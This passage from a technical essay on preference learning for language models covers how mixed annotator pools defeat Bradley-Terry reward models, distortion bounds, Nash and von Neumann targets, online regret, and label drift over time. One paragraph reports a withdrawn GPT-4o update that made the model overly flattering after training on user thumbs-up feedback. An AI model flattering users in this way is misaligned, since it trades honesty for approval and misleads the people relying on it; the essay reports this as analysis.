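In a hypothetical pool of annotators comparing three responses, A, B and C, half give A a reward 4 higher than B and give B and C equal rewards. The other half give A and B equal rewards and give B a reward 4 higher than C. The pool therefore prefers A to B with probability (0.982 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.741, and B to C with the same probability. Every annotator gives A a reward 4 higher than C, so the pool prefers A to C with probability 0.982.

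No single set of rewards can reproduce these three numbers. A probability of 0.741 implies a gap of 1.05, and two such gaps add up to 2.10, which predicts that A beats C with probability 0.891. The pooled comparisons of A with B understate the strength of feeling, because they average people who care a great deal with people who don't care at all. (The average gap is 2, not 1.05.)

The rewards a model learns from this pool depend on which pairs it is trained on. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B and of B with C, the fitted gap between A and C is 2.1. If they contain only comparisons of A with C, the gap is 4.0, and if all three pairs are equally common, it is about 2.6. In online learning, the current policy determines which pairs appear, so the learner's target can move during training even when annotators' preferences stay fixed. A developer therefore cannot conclude from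 a shift in the fitted rewards that annotators have changed their minds.

As with a preference cycle, the fit can match every past comparison of A with B and of B with C and still mispredict a new pair. Here, its prediction for A against C is off by 0.09.

### Popularity and average reward

A correct estimate of the population preference can still point to the wrong response. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B by a reward gap of 2, and 40 per cent prefer B to A by 10. The pool prefers A with probability

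0.6 · σ(2) + 0.4 · σ(−10) = 0.53

yet B is better on average, by 0.4 · 10 − 0.6 · 2 = 2.8. A reward model trained on the pooled labels learns a gap of 0.11 in favour of A. With β at 1 and a reference model that produces both responses equally often, the resulting policy returns A 53 per cent of the time, while the best policy for the average reward would return it 6 per cent of the time. This violates the shared-target claim, and the resulting shortfall of about 0.85 per round is permanent.

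The loss occurs because the logistic function is nearly flat at its ends. A person with a gap of 5 already chooses B more than 99 per cent of the time, and a gap of 10 hardly raises that. If the minority's gap were 5 instead of 10, B's average lead would drop from 2.8 to 0.8, but the pool's probability of preferring A would rise only from 0.528 to 0.531. Labels from a pool in which everyone prefers A by 0.11 would look exactly the same as those in the original example.

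Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants. The average reward makes sense as a target only if one person's gap of 10 represents five times the benefit of another person's gap of 2. A developer who rejects such comparisons may be content with a response that most people prefer, and the pooled labels contain the right information for that goal.

### What a pooled reward model learns

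With more than two responses, the pooled model's ranking follows the Borda score, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda score of a response is the average probability that it beats an opponent drawn from a stated distribution μ:

Borda(y) = sum over y′ of μ(y′) · P*(x, y, y′)

According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell observed in 2023 that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to labels from a mixed pool of annotators ranks responses by their Borda scores, provided that both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ.

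With enough data, the fitted model predicts exactly the share of comparisons that each response won, which is the response's Borda score. This predicted share rises with the response's fitted reward and depends on nothing else about the response, so a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

The ranking therefore depends on μ, and in online learning μ changes with the policy. We can add a third response, C, to the last example. The majority values C as much as B, and the minority places it halfway between A and B, 5 above A. On average, B is best, C second and A last. The pool prefers A to B and A to C with probability 0.53 each, and B to C with probability 0.70.

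If the learner samples all three equally often, the Borda scores are 0.56 for B, 0.52 for A and 0.42 for C, so the fitted reward correctly ranks B first. It also ranks C last, so the policy produces C less often. Once C makes up less than about 15 per cent of the responses in the data, B's wins over C no longer outweigh its narrow losses to A, and A ranks first. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that produces the three equally often, C's share of new responses falls to about 1 per cent. A learner that draws both responses from its current policy therefore ends up favouring A, the worst of the three on average, even though the pool's preferences never changed.

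### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure how bad this loss can get using distortion, a quantity from voting theory. Distortion is the best average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that a method produces, in the worst case over all possible pools. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best possible average utility.

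In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses y over y′ with probability σ( s · [u(y) − u(y′)] ). The parameter s is the same for all users and sets how reliably they choose what they prefer. (The paper calls it β, the letter used above for the KL coefficient.) If a user picks their least favourite response over their favourite one 1 per cent of the time, s is about 4.6. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, assumes a policy class that can represent any distribution over responses, and lets the number of labels go to infinity. It caps the KL divergence from the reference model at a fixed budget instead of subtracting a penalty. Gölz and colleagues show that the two are equivalent in the relevant sense.

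Most of the bounds contain the same expression:

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

D(s) is the ratio of the logistic curve's slope at zero, where small differences in utility show up clearly in the labels, to its average slope between zero and the largest possible difference. It is 1.08 at s = 1, 2.34 at s = 4.6 and 5.0 at s = 10.

No method can guarantee a distortion below D(s) if each user gives only one label and the number of responses is large. The proof constructs a pool of users whose labels contain no information. For example, at s = 4.6, suppose 2.3 per cent of users value response *a* at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value *a* at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few strong preferences for *a* balance the many weak ones against it, so every comparison is equally likely to go either way. Response *a* has an average utility of 0.023 and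 the others have 0.0098, a ratio of about 2.34, but no method can identify *a* from the labels.

With two or more labels per user, a method could in principle detect the minority from correlations between each person's labels. The lower bound still holds for every method, including RLHF, that gives little weight to a Condorcet loser, a response that loses most of its comparisons against each of the others.

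| Method | Limit on divergence from the reference model | Distortion | At s = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per user | With or without | At least D(s) | At least 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | None | More than D(s), at most D(s)² | Between 2.34 and 5.5 |
| RLHF and DPO | Fixed KL budget | Grows at least exponentially in s | No upper bound given |
| RLHF and DPO, pairs not drawn independently | Fixed KL budget | Unbounded for every s | Unbounded |
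| Nash learning | With or without | Exactly D(s) | 2.34 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, and in this setting it produces the same policy as RLHF. Without a KL limit, both assign all probability to the response with the highest Borda score. For large s, their distortion is at least about s, roughly twice that of the best method.

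The exponential result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the responses that users compare and those that the policy can produce. Suppose almost all comparisons involve a response c that most users love. Most users value response a slightly and response b not at all, but a tiny minority values only b. Both a and b nearly always lose to c. If the minority is large enough (about one user in 5,000 at s = 10), b wins slightly more often than a, so the fitted reward ranks b higher. The reference model hardly ever produces c, and the KL budget is too small to change that, so the policy can only produce a or b. It favors b, even though b has an average utility of 0.0002 and a has 0.1.

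Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the compared responses come from the reference model. Online learning doesn't clearly fit that case, because its first pairs come from the reference model but later ones come from policies that have moved away from it. Algorithms that take one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model also violate the condition that both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. Without that condition, RLHF's distortion has no general bound.

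Nash learning from human feedback, a method by Munos and colleagues, looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy within the KL budget, including the one with the highest average utility. The policy's average utility can fall short of that maximum by a factor of at most D(s), because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines whose slopes differ by that factor. This guarantee holds for every pool, reference model and way of choosing pairs, so changes in the sampled pairs during online learning do not weaken it.

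All of these figures are worst cases, and a typical pool of annotators may lose much less. The bounds for a finite number of labels also depend on the smallest probability with which any response appears in a comparison. A language model has so many possible responses that this probability is practically zero, so those bounds can't be used to estimate how many labels a developer would need.

### What the remedies need

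Several remedies need information that anonymous binary labels lack. The easiest is to keep every annotator's label. Developers often train on the majority vote instead, which exaggerates agreement: if each of three annotators prefers y with probability 0.755, the majority prefers y with probability 0.85, and the fitted gap rises from 1.13 to 1.73. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on majority votes gave the chosen response an average 0.79 probability of winning on pairs where annotators agreed, compared with 0.67 when the model was trained on all labels.

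Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, even when trained on all annotators' labels, treated pairs of responses on which annotators disagreed much like pairs on which they agreed. They therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. This raised by 0.16 the probability that a random disputed pair would be ranked as more contested than a random agreed one. The method identifies contested pairs but doesn't determine which response the policy should prefer.

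If the data set identifies annotators and each of them labels many pairs, a developer can fit a separate reward function for each one and then average them. Without identifiers, some of the information this requires can't be recovered. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that no method that minimizes an average loss over the data, as maximum likelihood does, can consistently estimate how much reward gaps vary between annotators. But identifiers help little when each person labels only a few pairs. Participants in the experiment by de Langis and colleagues labelled ten pairs each, far too few to fit a personal reward function.

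Fitting each annotator separately also creates a problem of scale. The gaps between a person's fitted scores reflect both how strong their preferences are and how consistently they choose, so careful annotators would have more influence on the average than careless ones with equally strong preferences.

Mixture models need less data from each person because they assume that annotators fall into a few types. A common procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating each annotator's type and refitting the reward function or policy for each type. The developer must still choose how to combine the types. Some methods maximize the reward of the worst-off type.

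Mixture models work only if the data determine the annotator types, and single pairwise labels don't. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state that if annotators differ and supply only pairwise preferences, the distribution of their preferences is not identifiable, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues with a similar argument for collecting three-way feedback.

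Rankings can distinguish indifference from disagreement when pairwise comparisons can't. For example, in one pool of annotators, everyone is indifferent between A, B and C. In another, half strongly prefer A to B and B to C, and half have the opposite order. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both pools. But if each annotator ranks all three options, the indifferent pool produces all six possible orders equally often, while the divided pool almost always produces ABC or CBA.

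One ranking per person is not always enough, though. A third pool, made up of six equal groups that each strongly prefer a different order, would produce all six orders equally often, just as the indifferent pool does. To tell these two pools apart, a developer would have to limit the number of types in advance or collect several rankings from the same people. The claim that rankings are necessary applies only when each annotator gives one anonymous label. If identified annotators each give many labels, pairwise comparisons are sufficient.

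*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the time each annotator takes to decide, and needs neither rankings nor identifiers. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, evidence builds up as a random walk whose average speed v is the person's utility gap between the two options. The person chooses one option if the walk reaches b first and the other if it reaches −b first. If one ignores the time, the choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a gap of 2bv.

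People decide faster when their preferences are stronger, so decision times still distinguish preference strengths at the flat ends of the logistic curve, where choice frequencies barely differ. In the earlier pool, 60 per cent prefer A by 2 and 40 per cent prefer B by 10. With b at one half, members of the majority take 0.19 time units on average and members of the minority take 0.05. The estimator codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that is larger for faster answers, and takes the average. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected result equals the average utility gap for every possible pool, even if each person answers only once. The estimator would therefore favour B in this example, where a count of the choices favours A.

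The weights depend on b, which the researchers estimate from the same response times. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if all annotators share the same b and no one's utility gap exceeds a fixed limit. The method matched a version given b in advance in tests on simulated data and on a data set of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. The estimate from choices alone stayed biased even with more data.

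Labels for language models would be a harder test. Standard data sets don't record response times, and an annotator's time on a pair includes reading, which the basic model leaves out. The pairs that de Langis and colleagues used averaged 356 words, including the prompt, so reading probably takes most of the time and varies with length. People also stop reading at different points. Slower readers did disagree more often in that experiment, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but the difference in speed was only about 7 per cent. Echenique and colleagues describe a correction for time not spent on the decision itself. The assumption of a shared b may be harder to defend, because it means that a hurried crowdworker and a careful expert need the same amount of evidence before they choose.

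## Dropping the scalar reward but keeping the preferences fixed

The preferences of a mixed pool of annotators generally don't have the Bradley-Terry form, so many theorists no longer assume it. They let P* be any function for which the probabilities of preferring y to y′ and y′ to y add up to one, and call this a general preference model. They still assume that every label comes from the same P* and that realizability holds.

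### Cycles and the Condorcet winner

Suppose a pool of annotators consists of three equal groups, each with a fixed ranking of three responses. From best to worst, the first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, so a randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B with probability 2/3. The same probability holds for preferring B to C and C to A. No reward function can produce this cycle, even though every annotator is consistent. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 0.5 for each pair.

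A Condorcet winner is a response preferred to every other response with probability above one half. This pool has none, because each response loses to one of the others.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward function can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle. Matching the majority is a weaker requirement than matching the probabilities. For example, the earlier pool with probabilities of 0.741, 0.741 and 0.982 has no cycle, and A is its Condorcet winner, but no Bradley-Terry rewards reproduce all three.

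They also prove that if at least three labellers each draw a random ranking from a distribution in a broad family, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case, all rankings are equally likely. A newly drawn annotator is then equally likely to prefer either of two responses, so P* contains no cycle and a constant reward fits it. Cycles arise only in the majority votes of a small panel, one time in 18 with three labellers and three responses. The theorem is most relevant, then, when the same few people supply all the labels. Cycles among poor responses also do little harm, so it matters more whether a Condorcet winner exists. In this model, with three labellers and n responses, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n.

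### The von Neumann winner

Most early algorithms for dueling bandits assumed a Condorcet winner. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) proposed a target that always exists, the von Neumann winner, which is a randomized policy that no other policy beats with probability above one half. They treat the table of preference probabilities as a two-player zero-sum game, which has a solution by von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem.

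In the three-group pool, let a policy return A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always returns A, it wins with probability

a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3 = 1/2 + (c − b)/6

This is at least one half only if c ≥ b. Likewise, the condition is a ≥ c against an opponent that always returns B, and b ≥ a against one that always returns C. All three probabilities must be equal, so the von Neumann winner returns each response a third of the time.

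The shares need not be equal. If the three groups make up 40, 20 and 40 per cent of the pool, A beats B with probability 0.8, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each. The von Neumann winner then returns C 60 per cent of the time and A and B 20 per cent each. If a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner always returns it.

The Borda score also gives a winner for every pool, but Dudík and colleagues object that duplicates can change it. In the 40-20-40 pool, A has the highest Borda score if each response is compared with the others equally often. With four identical copies of C instead of one, the scores become 0.48 for A, 0.50 for each copy of C and 0.52 for B, so B wins. In the von Neumann winner, the copies share C's 60 per cent probability and the probabilities of A and B stay the same. This stability is useful for language models, which can phrase the same answer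 in many ways.

### The game between two policies

For language models, theorists add the KL penalty to the game. The first player chooses a policy π to make the following payoff large, and the second chooses π′ to make it small:

J(π, π′) = P*(π, π′) − β · KL(π, π₀) + β · KL(π′, π₀)

Here P*(π, π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′, averaged over prompts. If the players swap policies, the payoff changes from J to 1 − J. The game is therefore symmetric, and at its equilibrium both players use the same policy π* and the payoff is one half. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the name regularized von Neumann winner for this policy. It gives each response a probability proportional to

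π₀(y | x) · exp( P*(y beats π*) / β )

This is the earlier formula for the best policy, with a response's chance of beating π* in place of its reward.

The substitution changes the meaning of β. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model does hold, two responses have rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model produces them equally often. At β = 1, the reward objective returns the better response 73 per cent of the time, but the equilibrium policy returns it only 56 per cent of the time, because winning probabilities differ less than rewards. The equilibrium policy reaches 73 per cent when β is about 0.23. Regret bounds for the two objectives at the same β therefore describe different policies.

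Regret now measures how badly an opponent could beat the learner:

shortfall of πₜ = 1/2 − (lowest value of J(πₜ, π′) over all opponents π′)

In the pool with three equal groups and no penalty, a policy that always returns A loses to C two thirds of the time, so its shortfall is 1/6. After a million rounds, its regret would be about 167,000. Some papers use the duality gap, which is the sum of the most an opponent can gain in each of the two roles. In a symmetric game, the duality gap is twice the shortfall.

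Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximizing a reward, even if P* is known. The best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so a learner that always trains to beat its latest version can cycle among the three without settling. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that several methods approach the equilibrium only on average over all the policies they produce, and that storing every past language model is impractical. Their method takes a trial step, then updates the original policy using win rates against the trial policy. In the regularized game, the final policy converges at a geometric rate, but noise in the win rates leaves a permanent error that grows with the noise variance. The online theorems for language models avoid the difficulty of finding the equilibrium by assuming that the learner can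 compute it exactly for any fitted preference model.

### Online guarantees

Dudík and colleagues' first algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm against each other, and it also works when an adversary changes the preferences. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, its regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of possible responses. The algorithm also needs memory proportional to the number of policies. Both are too large for a language model, so later work relies on classes of preference functions that share information between responses.

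*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gave the first such guarantee with a KL penalty. In each round, its algorithm fits a preference model to all past labels and computes that model's equilibrium policy, called the main agent. It then chooses a second policy, the enhancer, so that candidate preference models with similar predictions on past data differ as much as possible in how often they predict the enhancer will beat the main agent. Finally, it collects m new labels comparing responses from the two policies.

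The theorem sets the number of rounds T to at least twice the eluder dimension and the batch size to

m = 18 · T · log( 2·T·N / δ ) / ε²

where N is the number of candidate preference models. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the main agents then has a shortfall of at most ε. With T at 20, a million candidates, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, this comes to about 800,000 labels per round, or 16 million in total. Wu and colleagues read the result as implying regret of order √T.

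Ye and colleagues also tested a practical version on a seven-billion-parameter model, using a larger preference model as the judge. After three rounds, its responses beat those of an offline version 78 per cent of the time. They did not compare it with an online Bradley-Terry method, so the gain may come entirely from online data. The judge was also a single fixed model, so the preferences could not change.

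Their own 2025 logarithmic bound improved on this rate without an enhancer. However, it includes a factor of exp(9/β), which is about 8 · 10¹⁶ at β = 0.23, the value at which the game matches the reward objective in the example above.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, remove the exponential factor by assuming more about P*. In their generalized bilinear preference model, each response has a known list of d features, φ(x, y), and

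P*(x, y, y′) = μ( φ(x, y)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y′) )

The function μ converts a score into a probability, as the logistic function does. The algorithm has to learn Θ, a d-by-d skew-symmetric matrix, which means the entry for features i and j is the negative of the entry for j and i. Swapping the responses therefore reverses the sign of the score.

The rank of Θ is at most 2r, where r is the number of separate planes in which responses interact. One plane is enough for the cycle of A, B and C. If the three responses are equally spaced around a circle, and the score for a pair is 0.8 times the sine of the angle from its first response to its second, each score around the cycle is 0.69, which gives a probability of 2/3. One plane can also represent a Bradley-Terry reward, if one feature is the reward and the other is the same for all responses. But one plane cannot represent both this cycle and a fourth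 response that beats all three, because a response beats only those within half a turn ahead of it, and the three do not all fit within half a turn.

For their theorems, Lee and colleagues also assume feature diversity, meaning that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. A constant C measures how much the responses vary in the direction where they vary least, and it is at most 1/d.

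The analysis covers two algorithms. In every round, greedy sampling takes the first response from the equilibrium of the current fit and the second from the exploration policy. Explore-then-commit takes both responses from the exploration policy for an initial period, fits a low-rank Θ, and then uses a single policy for all remaining rounds. The table omits constants and most logarithmic factors.

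| Result | Structure of P* | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Belongs to a finite class | d²/ε² labels for a shortfall of ε, where d is the eluder dimension |
| Wu and colleagues | Belongs to a finite class | Regret of exp(9/β) · d · log T |
| Lee and colleagues, greedy sampling | Bilinear in d known features | Regret of d⁴ · (log T)² / (β·C) or d² · √(T/C), whichever is smaller |
| Lee and colleagues, explore-then-commit | Bilinear with rank at most 2r | Regret of √(r·T/β) / C² or (r·T²)^(1/3) / C^(4/3), whichever is smaller |

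The polynomial factors are still large. With ten features, the best possible C of 0.1, β at 1 and all constants set to one, greedy sampling's logarithmic bound is about 13 million after a million rounds. A greedy policy cannot lose more than 1 per round, so this bound becomes informative only after roughly 20 million rounds. For explore-then-commit with r = 1, the bound after a million rounds is about 260,000. Lee and colleagues' main theoretical finding is that the fast rate does not require the KL divergence, because any penalty with enough curvature gives a shortfall proportional to the squared estimation error.

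### An unbeatable policy may not be the most valuable one

With a general preference model, the theorems cover cyclic preferences and every mixed pool whose composition is fixed. The equilibrium doesn't depend on which pairs the learner compares, whereas the rewards fitted to a mixed pool do.

The equilibrium policy is hard to beat, but annotators may value another policy more. In the 40-20-40 pool, suppose each annotator values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. Always returning A gives an average value of 0.6. The von Neumann winner gives 0.5, because it mostly returns C, which beats A but is the last choice of 40 per cent of annotators. Strength of preference also has no effect on the equilibrium. If 60 per cent of annotators slightly prefer A to B and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, the von Neumann winner without a penalty always returns A. Any claim about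 the value to individual annotators needs a separate argument, such as the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues.

Liu, Long and colleagues show that without a KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes several responses if and only if no Condorcet winner exists. So if 51 per cent of annotators prefer one response to each alternative, the policy always returns that response, even though the equilibrium is sometimes recommended as a way to preserve minority views.

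### Whether real labels contain cycles

The evidence for cycles in human labels of language model responses is mostly indirect. Ye and colleagues cite psychological studies of intransitive choice. They add that Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70 per cent of labels correctly, but chance variation in the labels could explain this. If annotators prefer the better response with probability 0.755, as in the earlier example, even a perfect model of P* predicts only 75.5 per cent of labels correctly.

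Measurements on AI judges are more direct. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 10.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses from two public data sets. A judge with noisy Bradley-Terry preferences would also produce cycles if it labelled each pair once. For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, it would produce a cycle 12.7 per cent of the time. The reported rate is therefore evidence against the Bradley-Terry model only if the judge's answers contain little random variation.

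Repeated labels could settle the matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each pair of three responses gets one label, the labels are equally likely to form a cycle in either direction. In the pool with three equal groups, with a new annotator for every label, the probability is 30 per cent for one direction and 4 per cent for the other. Majority votes would also work, since with 51 labels on each pair they would reproduce the cycle about 98 per cent of the time. A data set with only two responses per prompt cannot reveal a cycle.

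When cycles occur, they may have the same origin as in the three-group pool. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a language model's cyclic choices can result from several orderings, each internally consistent. If a judge independently draws one of these orderings for each comparison, with fixed probabilities, its labels still follow a single P*.

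### Whether general models predict labels better

Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a general preference model on the same data and tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. When both were eight-billion-parameter Llama models, the general model was 94.8 per cent accurate on reasoning, compared with 87.8 per cent for the Bradley-Terry model. It was 1.8 points more accurate on safety, and the two models were within half a point of each other in both chat categories. Reasoning questions usually have a correct answer, so cyclic preferences seem an unlikely explanation for the gain. The general model reads both responses together, which may make errors easier to spot.

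The model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents transitive preferences with a difference between two scalar rewards and cyclic preferences with a skew-symmetric score like that of Lee and colleagues, then adds the two. On artificial data in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, it learned faster and more accurately than a purely skew-symmetric model. The researchers built these cycles from the separate quality ratings in an existing data set, so the test shows what the model can represent but not how often people's preferences are cyclic.

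On RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses, the average scores were close.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best skew-symmetric model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize the combined model's result on questions with several valid answers, where it scored 74.51 per cent with Llama and the other two models scored 73.53. All scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference is one test item. Removing one of the combined model's constraints raised the Llama average to 71.3 in one configuration, which suggests gaps of this size depend on details of the design. The model also separates the cyclic and transitive parts imperfectly. The theory requires the features of the cyclic part to average zero, but in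 a trained model they did not, and the researchers accept that this part may contain some transitive signal.

The differences were larger between policies trained with the preference models. With Gemma as the preference model, the policy trained with the combined model and a new schedule won 46.8 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9 per cent for the policy trained with Bradley-Terry and a standard schedule. In iteration t, the new schedule multiplies the transitive part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first iteration. These win rates come from the third iteration, where the weights were still 1.58 for the transitive part and 0.42 for the cyclic part, so most of the training signal came from the scalar reward.

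### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry as an approximation

These results are good reasons for developers to keep the Bradley-Terry model as a default. It predicts labels almost as well as the alternatives and needs only one score per response, while a model that takes responses in pairs has to compare every pair to rank them. The policy that maximizes the fitted reward also has a simple formula, so developers don't have to compute an equilibrium.

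The loss from ignoring a cycle depends on how strong the cycle is. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.52 each, and the objective has no penalty, a policy that always returns A falls short by only 0.02 per round. This loss does not shrink over time and adds up to 20,000 over a million rounds, but it may be smaller than the estimation error of a more flexible model. Ignoring cycles is harder to defend for questions of opinion on which large groups disagree, because strong cycles are more plausible there.

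### General preferences still have to stay fixed

The word "general" in "general preference model" refers only to how the model relates one response to another. Ye and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all draw the label in every round from the same P*, so their theorems still require accuracy and constancy. The dependence on constancy is clearest in the explore-then-commit algorithm, which stops learning after the initial period. In the "time-varying game" that Huang and colleagues use for training, the variation comes from their own schedule, and their convergence theorem requires the changing scores to approach a fixed preference model.

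Fitting a general preference model can also conceal a change in preferences. Suppose all annotators rank the responses A, B, C during the first third of training, B, C, A during the second and C, A, B during the last. If every pair is equally common in each period, the pooled labels favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, exactly as in the pool with three equal groups. A general preference model fits these frequencies perfectly, and its von Neumann winner returns each response a third of the time. But at every point in training all annotators shared a first choice, and by the end it is C. The mixed policy beats C with a probability of only 1/6, counting a tie as half a win.

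## Whether the same question gets the same label over time

Checking whether preferences stayed constant while the labels were collected requires asking the same source the same question again later, because a good fit to the pooled labels does not establish it. Experiments on online learning rarely do this, because in most of them the judge is a program that stays the same throughout.

### Frozen models as judges

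In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, the frozen preference model that supplied the labels also scored the finished policies, so the online policy's win rate measures how well it learned that one model's preferences. They also tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a set of prompts on which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses with its own. The online policy won 17.7 per cent of the comparisons and the offline policy 9.4 per cent. Online data therefore also improved results under a judge that was not used in training, but neither judge changed during the experiment.

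Asghari et al. and Xie et al. also used a single fixed judge, so none of the three experiments can show whether people give the same question the same label over time.

A developer can also use a frozen judge in production. The judge's preferences then stay fixed, but if they differ from the ones the developer cares about, its stable labels can lead the policy to the wrong target. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a mismatch. In that study, 87 people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about them and one without. On pairs where the person had a clear preference, a language model acting as judge picked the same response only 59.6 per cent of the time, even though it could see the same facts. Automatic judges also chose the personalized response much more often than the people did.

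### When the source of labels changes

A long project may replace its judge, which can change the labels that the same questions get. Ye and colleagues trained a smaller preference model from Gemma and a larger one from Llama. On the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, the Gemma model picked the right response 80.7 per cent of the time and the Llama model 94.8 per cent. A developer who replaced the smaller model with the larger one would change between about 14 and 25 per cent of the labels on such pairs. The new labels would be more accurate overall, but the old ones would stay in the data, and both would be fitted as if they came from one P*.

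New instructions can have a similar effect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the overall similarity of pairs of responses on a scale from 1 to 5. On the second day, the same people rated the same pairs for similarity in meaning and form separately. One pair, which the researchers had edited to have the same layout but different content, received an average of 2.1 for overall similarity, 2.0 for meaning and 4.0 for form.

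Instructions for preference labels are similarly open to interpretation. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A revised guideline that specified one of these meanings could change P* abruptly.

The pool of annotators can change too. In PluriHarms, a data set in which people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often each annotator gave clearly different scores to similar prompts. Annotators who did so more often than the median rated harm 13 points lower on average. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing these annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. If a developer started removing such annotators halfway through training, the population preference would shift even though every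 remaining annotator answered as before.

The filtered labels are not necessarily more accurate. An annotator who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict raters instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward models.

Labels can also vary over time when they come from product users, because users decide for themselves when to respond. In May 2025, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, too flattering. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. This could happen without any change in users' tastes, because the new signal rewarded something different from the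 old one.

A developer who records the source of every label can compare old and new sources on the same pairs, but changes within a single person are harder to detect.

### Asking the same people again

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, over as much as two weeks. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients in a new random order so that participants would not recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. They may have been more careful than those who dropped out.

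For each repeated scenario, the researchers counted how many of a participant's answers differed from the one that participant gave most often. On average, between 6 and 20 per cent of answers differed, depending on the scenario. Participants were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a smaller test with chat responses. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They had preferred one response in every pair the first time, and they preferred the same one again in 51 pairs (68 per cent). The other 24 include ties as well as reversals, because the study counts a tie on the second occasion as a change. If ties were as common then as in the study's main data (18 per cent), they would account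 for about 14 of the 24. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the 68 per cent is at least ten percentage points either way.

Qiu and colleagues found their annotators more consistent. Each of the eight annotators saw three pairs a second time in each round, with the two responses swapped. Out of 24 repeats for each question, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

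This result is compatible with the other two. The repeats came at least 12 items after the originals, probably around ten minutes at the study's pace, so they don't measure changes over days. Annotators also judged how alike two responses were, not which one they liked better. Finally, a one-point change is small on a five-point scale, but a binary label reverses if a person's view crosses the midpoint.

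### How much chance variation would explain

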